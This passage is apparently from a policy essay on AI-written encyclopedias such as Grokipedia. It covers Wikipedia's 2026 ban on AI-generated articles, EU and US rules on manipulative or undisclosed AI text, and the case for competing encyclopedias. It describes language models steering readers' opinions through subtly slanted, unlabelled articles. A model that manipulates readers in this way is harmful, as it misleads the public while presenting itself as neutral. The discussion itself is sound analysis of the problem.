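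### Wikipedia's rules on AI

On 20 March 2026, English Wikipedia's editors adopted a policy against using language models to generate or rewrite articles. According to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content*, a growing number of administrative reports concerned problems with language models, and editors were being overwhelmed. Boing Boing's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026) describes two exceptions. Editors may use a model for basic copyedits to their own writing, provided they check the changes and the model adds no content, and they may use one to translate whole articles. German Wikipedia had adopted a ban in February, which almost two-thirds of voters supported, according to heise online's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated articles, AI may only assist*.

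Wikipedia's editors said they adopted the rule because AI text often breaks the site's content policies. They did not cite steering, but the rule also protects the variety of Wikipedia's editors. If several hundred contributors to an article drafted with the same chatbot, they would be more likely to make the same errors, and the chatbot's owner would gain some influence over the article without editing it.

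Enforcement will be imperfect. Wikipedia has software that flags likely AI text and warns editors who paste material from a chatbot, but someone who retypes or lightly rewrites a paragraph may get past it. The translation exception could also import a slant from a language edition with few editors, such as Croatian Wikipedia in the past.

Wikipedia's editors had already rejected Grokipedia as a source in late 2025. The Chenab Times' *Wikipedia Declares ‘Grokipedia’ an Unreliable Source* (2026) gives their main reasons. Language models invent things and make claims hard to trace, readers cannot edit or openly contest Grokipedia's text, and many of its articles derive from Wikipedia. If Wikipedia cited an article that had copied one of Wikipedia's own errors, the error would seem to have independent support. From 31 October 2025, four days after Grokipedia's launch, Wikipedia's software either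 warned editors who tried to link to it or logged the attempt.

### The law in Europe

The European Union's AI Act bans AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, as ComplianceHub notes. It covers only techniques that appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause or are likely to cause significant harm. A regulator would find it very hard to prove this about a biography that contains only true statements and moves opinions by a tenth of a standard deviation.

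The rules on labelling are more likely to affect an AI-written encyclopedia. Since 2 August 2026, anyone who publishes AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest has had to disclose that it is AI-generated. Text is exempt if a person has reviewed or edited it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. Review by Grok alone would not seem to qualify, but an operator could avoid the label by hiring people to review the articles. Amendments to the Act that took effect on 27 July kept the August date, according to Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI*.

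A separate rule requires AI systems to mark their output so that software can detect it. Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026* explains that systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply, and that output from before August does not need a mark. Many of Grokipedia's older articles may therefore remain unmarked until Grok rewrites them. Marks could help AI companies keep such text out of their training data. They would do little to protect readers from steering, since Gallegos and colleagues found that labelling a message as AI-written barely changed its effect.

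The EU also has a voluntary code for developers of general-purpose models, and xAI has signed the code's safety and security chapter. The Future of Life Institute quotes a measure under which signatories include the system prompt in a report on each model. But that report goes to the EU's AI Office, not to the public, and it may not cover the instructions for a separate product such as an encyclopedia.

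The Digital Services Act requires more openness, but only from very large services. Online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess risks to civic debate and elections, pay for independent audits and give approved researchers access to data. Wikipedia has been designated as such a platform since 2023. Grokipedia had an estimated 6.7 million visits worldwide in June 2026, so it would be far below the threshold even if every visit came from a different person in the EU. Its operator might also argue that it isn't a platform, because the law defines platforms as services that publish what their users provide.

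### The law in the United States

In July 2025 President Trump signed an order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". Under it, agencies may buy only language models that follow two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Vendors must not intentionally build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. Guidance issued by the White House budget office in December 2025 requires agencies to write these principles into their contracts, obtain basic documentation about the model and give users a way to report answers that break the rules.

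The order covers what the government buys, not what a company publishes on its own website, so xAI could sell agencies a neutral Grok and still run a slanted encyclopedia. It lets vendors meet the neutrality requirement partly by disclosing information such as system prompts or evaluations, and this is its most useful idea for other purposes.

American law would probably stop the government from going much further. In *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974), the Supreme Court struck down a Florida law that made newspapers print replies from candidates they had attacked. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Court said that a state may not interfere with private speech "to advance its own vision of ideological balance". An encyclopedia that an owner deliberately slants looks much like a newspaper with an editorial line. The case for protection may be weaker when nobody chose the slant. In a separate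 opinion in *Moody*, Justice Barrett asked whether the same protection applies when a company leaves its decisions to an AI.

A law that required an encyclopedia to publish its definition of neutrality might face a legal challenge. In 2024 a federal appeals court sided with X against a similar California law, which made social networks report how they define and handle categories such as hate speech.

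### The case for letting encyclopedias compete

People have published opinionated reference works for centuries, and an owner who does so openly wrongs nobody. Steering is a problem when the work presents itself as neutral. A statement on each page that the encyclopedia is written from a conservative or a socialist viewpoint would solve much of that problem. Sanger has proposed something similar for competing articles within Wikipedia.

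Competition could also correct faults in Wikipedia that its own editors tolerate. Until recently, rivals failed because they lacked a large community of editors. Quillette counts 291,274 active editors on English Wikipedia, but only 20 on Conservapedia and 8 on Sanger's Citizendium. A language model removes this obstacle. If the writing costs near the $1.6 million estimated earlier for Grokipedia, a university, a church or a newspaper group could afford its own encyclopedia. Readers could compare them, and each publisher would have a reason to point out the others' omissions.

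Quillette also argues that a model can be harder for activists to capture than a volunteer community. It describes a user who repeatedly suggested edits favouring left-wing candidates to the article on Chile's 2025 elections. Grok rejected most of them as poorly sourced, irrelevant or not neutral. This is one case, and a reviewer that leaned right would also have rejected them. A fair test would need a user who just as persistently suggested edits favouring right-wing candidates.

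Competition helps only if readers compare encyclopedias, and few do. The rivals must also be independent, but most would probably rent a model from one of a few companies and start from Wikipedia's text. Competition may also weaken Wikipedia, which everyone else relies on. Gildersleve notes that Wikipedia gets its donors and new editors from its visitors, and that AI products built partly on its text are drawing those visitors away. He thinks Grokipedia's success matters less than whether it helps to discredit Wikipedia. Flores wants policymakers to strengthen public trust in institutions that use peer review, which she says include Wikipedia, and to focus on the general population instead of people who already hold extreme views.

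Having a government enforce neutrality could be worse than leaving the problem alone. Officials would have to decide what neutral means, and could then slant every encyclopedia in the country at once. Trump's order shows the difficulty, since its main example of an ideology that models must not favour is diversity, equity and inclusion. A later president could keep the wording and substitute a different example. The Soviet and Chinese governments also set the standard that encyclopedias had to meet, though they went much further.

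Rules about records carry less of this risk than rules about content. An official can check whether an encyclopedia keeps its old versions without judging whether Dana Orrell "shut" or "streamlined" the libraries. Even without a law, search engines and AI companies could favor reference works with complete public histories. An operator that depends on them for readers would then have a good reason to keep one, but a few large companies would also gain more say over which encyclopedias people see.
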